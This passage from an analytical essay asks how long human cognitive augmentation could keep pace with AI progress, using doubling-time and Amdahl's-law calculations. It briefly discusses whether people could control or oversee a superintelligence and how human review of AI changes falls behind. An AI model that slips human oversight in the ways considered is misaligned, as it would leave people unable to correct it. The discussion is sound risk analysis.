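With a six-month doubling time, a fourfold gain buys 6 × 2 = 12 months. The columns below use METR's three doubling times.

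| Gain (*k*) | Doubling every 89 days | Every 129 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 2 times | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| 1,000 times | 2.4 years | 3.5 years | 5.3 years |

The lead grows only with the logarithm of the gain from augmentation, so each further doubling of the gain adds the same few months. If an implant let someone communicate at 50 bits per second, about four times as fast as speech, her lead would last about eight months, even if speed were all that mattered.

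The model puts people and AI on a single scale, but no such scale exists. IQ points can't supply a value for *k*, since a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as clever as one with an IQ of 70. Time horizons don't quite work either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI could also be far ahead at coding while people stay ahead at something else for years.

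The model also assumes that the augmentation arrives while the person and the AI are still level. *We have to Upgrade* (2023) guesses that upgrading people would take about 15 years and that they would keep control for about six. In the nine years between, an AI that doubled every 196 days would improve about 110,000-fold. That number is only illustrative, because the trend may not last nine years, but it suggests that someone who wants to keep pace should usually prefer a modest augmentation now to a much better one in ten years.

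Finally, the model allows people to improve only once. If they could keep improving at the same rate as AI, they would never fall behind, and a later reply to the sceptics depends on this.

### When part of the work needs a person

The second model is about teams. A share *f* of the work has to pass through a person, and AI does the rest *s* times faster than before. The total speed-up is

1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

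Engineers call this Amdahl's law and apply it to computer programs that can only partly run in parallel. A project might take a person 100 hours, including 10 for decisions she wants to keep making herself. If AI does the other 90 hours of work 20 times as fast, that work takes 4.5 hours and the whole project takes 14.5, making it about 6.9 times as fast as before. However fast the AI becomes, her decisions still take 10 hours, so the project can never be more than 10 times as fast.

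Augmentation could shorten her 10 hours. The third column below assumes that it lets her make the same decisions in half the time.

| AI's speed on its share | Speed-up with the person as she is | With the person twice as fast | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 20 times | 6.9 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 16.9 | 100 |
| No limit | 10 | 20 | No limit |

The case for augmentation gets both stronger and weaker as AI speeds up. Doubling the person's speed raises the team's by only 22 per cent when the AI is 5 times faster, but by 85 per cent when it is 100 times faster, because her work then takes up most of the team's time. But the team also falls further behind an AI working alone, which weakens the case. When the AI is 100 times faster, she would have to make her decisions about nine times as fast for the team to take no more than twice as long as the AI alone.

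One real case is AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's work, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress there is about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and calculates that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. If AI did its share of the work 20 times faster, a 1.7-fold speed-up would mean that about 57 per cent of the work still ran at the old speed. Some of that slower work is people thinking, and some is waiting for computers to finish experiments, which augmentation wouldn't change.

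Amdahl's formula treats *f* as fixed, but a manager can change it. The easiest way to speed up the project is to cut the person's 10 hours, and competition will push managers to do that. The value of *f* could also rise without anyone choosing it, because a faster AI produces more work for her to review. The formula also leaves out how her work affects the quality of the result. Her 10 hours could prevent a disaster or, as in some of the trials of human-AI pairs, make the result worse.

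### The cyborg horse

On the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented people to horses in the age of the Model T. Somebody could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as the fastest racing car, but nobody could have built one with the technology of 1908. Even if the project had started 20 years before the first mass-market car, the cars would still have come first and kept getting faster.

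They argue that screens are already hard to beat for getting information into the brain, and keyboards for getting it out. Even if an implant let someone control ten computers at once by thought, an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster.

The analogy is strongest for implants whose added ability comes from machinery. Any engine powerful enough to make a horse as fast as a racing car could power a car instead, without also having to keep a horse alive. Similarly, a chip that did enough reasoning to bring its user level with a superintelligent AI would itself be a superintelligent AI, and it would work without the user.

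The analogy is weaker for methods that improve the brain with its own materials, such as genes or connections between brain regions, because those parts are no use without a brain. These methods avoid the engine problem but are still slow. The analogy also assumes that people are in a race with AI. Someone who only wants people to make the decisions may be content to direct AI, as a driver directs a car without needing to outrun it. But cars don't have goals and can't plan their own route, so Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that nobody would control a superintelligence the way a driver controls a car.

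The best-known estimate of how long augmentation would help comes from *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*. In it, Shulman (2023) writes that the enhancements on offer "absolutely don't suffice" to keep up with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people in general, for more than a few weeks or months. By then, AI research would be improving AI rapidly while brains stayed much the same, so a combination of human and AI would in effect be an AI system.

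Under the first model, with its 129-day doubling time, this estimate requires an augmentation that multiplies its user's ability by about 1.2 to keep her level with AI for one month, or by about 2.7 for six months. Either gain would be remarkable compared with anything yet shown for drugs, stimulation or implants in healthy people. If AI research sped up until AI ability doubled every month, even a fourfold gain would keep her level for only two months. Shulman's range looks reasonable, and perhaps generous, for a one-off gain.

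### Tools that improve along with AI

One reply is that augmentation can happen more than once. An augmentation that is itself an AI tool improves whenever AI does. Someone who used a chatbot in 2024 and uses a coding agent today has had several upgrades without surgery, so the first model's assumption of a single gain doesn't fit her.

AI tools are the only form of augmentation that has improved at anything like the pace of AI. But the improvement is in the tool, and the AI that a person using it competes with gets the same improvement, so she keeps pace only if she adds something the AI lacks. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* refers to the idea of "cyborg periods", in which each field goes through three stages: people do better than AI, then people with AI do best, then AI alone does best. Better tools help during the middle stage but don't stop it from ending.

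METR's November results suggest that research judgement is still in the middle stage, while much of coding seems closer to the end of it. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But OpenAI's stated goal is to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect that sometime in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Naam's figures give reason to doubt that date. But even if the extrapolated horizon is 133 times too long, making up the difference would take about seven doublings, or two and a half years at METR's pace. Naam's case for a long middle stage depends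 on slower growth, which the OpenAI task data don't clearly support.

### Letting AI do the neuroscience

AI could also speed up brain research. *We have to Upgrade* lists this first among the ways to shorten its 15-year timeline. The idea is plausible, since AI already helps trace neurons in brain scans and decode speech.

Amdahl's law applies here too, with patients' bodies as the slow part. Suppose that 5 of the 15 years go on surgery, healing, practice and follow-up in people, and that AI does the other 10 years of work 20 times faster. The programme then takes 5.5 years, a speed-up of 2.7. Faster AI can't bring it below 5 years unless regulators accept shorter trials. Neuralink's speech trial, for instance, has to follow participants for 12 months to count complications. AI research has delays too, but none of them involve waiting for people to heal, so the same AI would probably speed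 up AI research more than augmentation.

One commenter on the essay puts the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at "essentially zero". The commenter says that no prototype yet exists that makes even chimpanzees much cleverer, and that adapting one for people, with ethical review and testing, would take about 15 years. The commenter can imagine upgrades in 30 years if there are radical breakthroughs, but expects that superintelligent AI would usually arrive first.

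Shulman is more hopeful about whole brain emulation, which he thinks would be worth attempting with the help of early AGI. This plan still has AGI coming first, so it works only if the AGI is trustworthy or people can control it long enough to finish the emulation.

Other brain research besides emulation might also speed up AI. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that half-understood discoveries about how the brain represents thoughts would inspire AI researchers before biologists could use them to help anyone. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?*, a notice of a 2026 talk by Michael Bain, Allan McCay and Avinash Singh, describes a similar mechanism, in which better neurotechnology produces more brain data, neuroscientists use the data to build better models of the brain, and AI researchers can then use those models.

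The risk that augmentation research will speed up AI depends on the kind of research. Recordings from the part of the brain that moves the mouth probably teach AI developers very little, and complete wiring diagrams of the worm and the fly haven't obviously improved AI. Work on how the cortex learns from few examples would be much more useful to them, but large gains from implants may also require it. AI developers could also move faster, since they can try an idea on a computer within days, while an implant based on the same idea needs years of trials. Genetic routes carry the least risk of this kind, because parents can choose an embryo by its genetic score without anyone knowing how the variants in the score affect the brain.

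### Gains that help without parity

Shulman concludes that enhancement has to add value "mainly by making better initial decisions", such as getting the first AGI systems aligned, rather than by keeping people competitive. This aim is more promising because it doesn't matter if AI overtakes augmented people after they have made those decisions.

Checking AI's work is less promising. Suppose a reviewer can read 100 of the 1,000 changes that AI makes to a program each week. If the number of changes doubles every 129 days, her share falls from 10 per cent to 5 in that time. An augmentation that doubles her speed brings her back to 10 per cent, but 129 days later she is at 5 again. The first model follows the same pattern. She can avoid this by checking only the changes that could do serious harm, if she or some trusted software can tell which those are.

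Safety research lies between the two. A solution to a hard problem lasts, so more capable researchers need to stay ahead of AI only long enough to find it. The most ambitious version of this argument appears in a May 2026 post that links to *We have to Upgrade*. The post proposes connecting brain implants to a server, in the hope of producing people three to six standard deviations beyond the most capable person alive at the kinds of thinking that matter for preventing catastrophe. Such a person might negotiate a pause in AI development, or find a mathematical definition of corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down.

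This is a good argument for having a few hundred people that capable, if anyone could produce them, but the engineering is the problem. Supporters estimate that the approach needs a few hundred million connections, and therefore optical cables, an external power supply and probably a cooling system that pumps fluid between the skull and a radiator. They admit that regulators would be unlikely to approve cables and pipes coming out of a patient's head. Going from a thousand connections to 300 million takes 18 doublings. Even if the number doubled every year, seven times faster than the historical rate for recording neurons, it wouldn't reach 300 million until 2044.

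If the decisive research happens in the next two or three years, the only augmentations that can affect it are the weaker ones that researchers can use now. These are mostly AI tools, along with drugs that have small benefits for people who need to stay awake. Nobody knows whether a 5 per cent improvement in a safety researcher's concentration would change the outcome, but it would cost very little to provide. An implant programme, by contrast, could take money and talented people away from safety research during the same years.

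### Giving slow routes more time

Augmentation does better in all the calculations above if AI slows down. With a doubling time of three years, a fourfold gain would last six years instead of eight months. If AI development stopped, the gain would last as long as the halt, and even embryo selection, which takes about 20 years, would have time to work.

A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* who left a neuroscience PhD for AI safety thinks that enhancement needs AI to be delayed by about 20 more years, and that extra effort gains more time by delaying AI than by speeding up brain research. The commenter thinks this partly because they found that universities put many obstacles in the way of biomedical research meant to raise healthy people above normal. Favoring delay seems right for at least the next few years, because it helps every route to augmentation, and also safety research unrelated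 to it.

McConaghy argues against a slowdown in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*. He says it would work only if everyone took part, since a single defector could dominate the rest, and that the United States and China have too much at stake. He adds that governments might use safety as an excuse for surveillance and control. Since a slowdown would also leave the underlying problem unsolved, he says people might as well work on solutions such as faster brain interfaces.

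His doubts about a lasting worldwide halt are reasonable, but a partial or temporary slowdown can still help, for example if the leading companies take an extra two years and their closest rivals are two years behind. His last objection also counts against his own plan. In the interview, he expected superintelligence in three to ten years, and no known way to greatly improve cognition in healthy adults is likely to be ready by then. Accelerating brain interfaces could therefore solve the problem only if superintelligence arrived later than he expects, most likely because of the slowdown he rejects.

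A supporter of augmentation can't fully rely on all these replies at once, because a strict halt would stop AI tools from improving and deny neuroscience the more capable AI that was supposed to speed it up. Governments might reduce the conflict by allowing specialised systems for biology while restricting general ones, but inspectors would then have to tell the two apart.

Brain interfaces could conceivably help bring about a slowdown in AI development. Shulman suggests that American and Chinese leaders might use them to prove to each other that they were telling the truth about an AI treaty. Nothing close to this exists, and leaders could probably defeat present scanners by thinking about something else. Few heads of government would give a rival's engineers access to their brains. For now, inspectors could learn more by counting chips in data centres.
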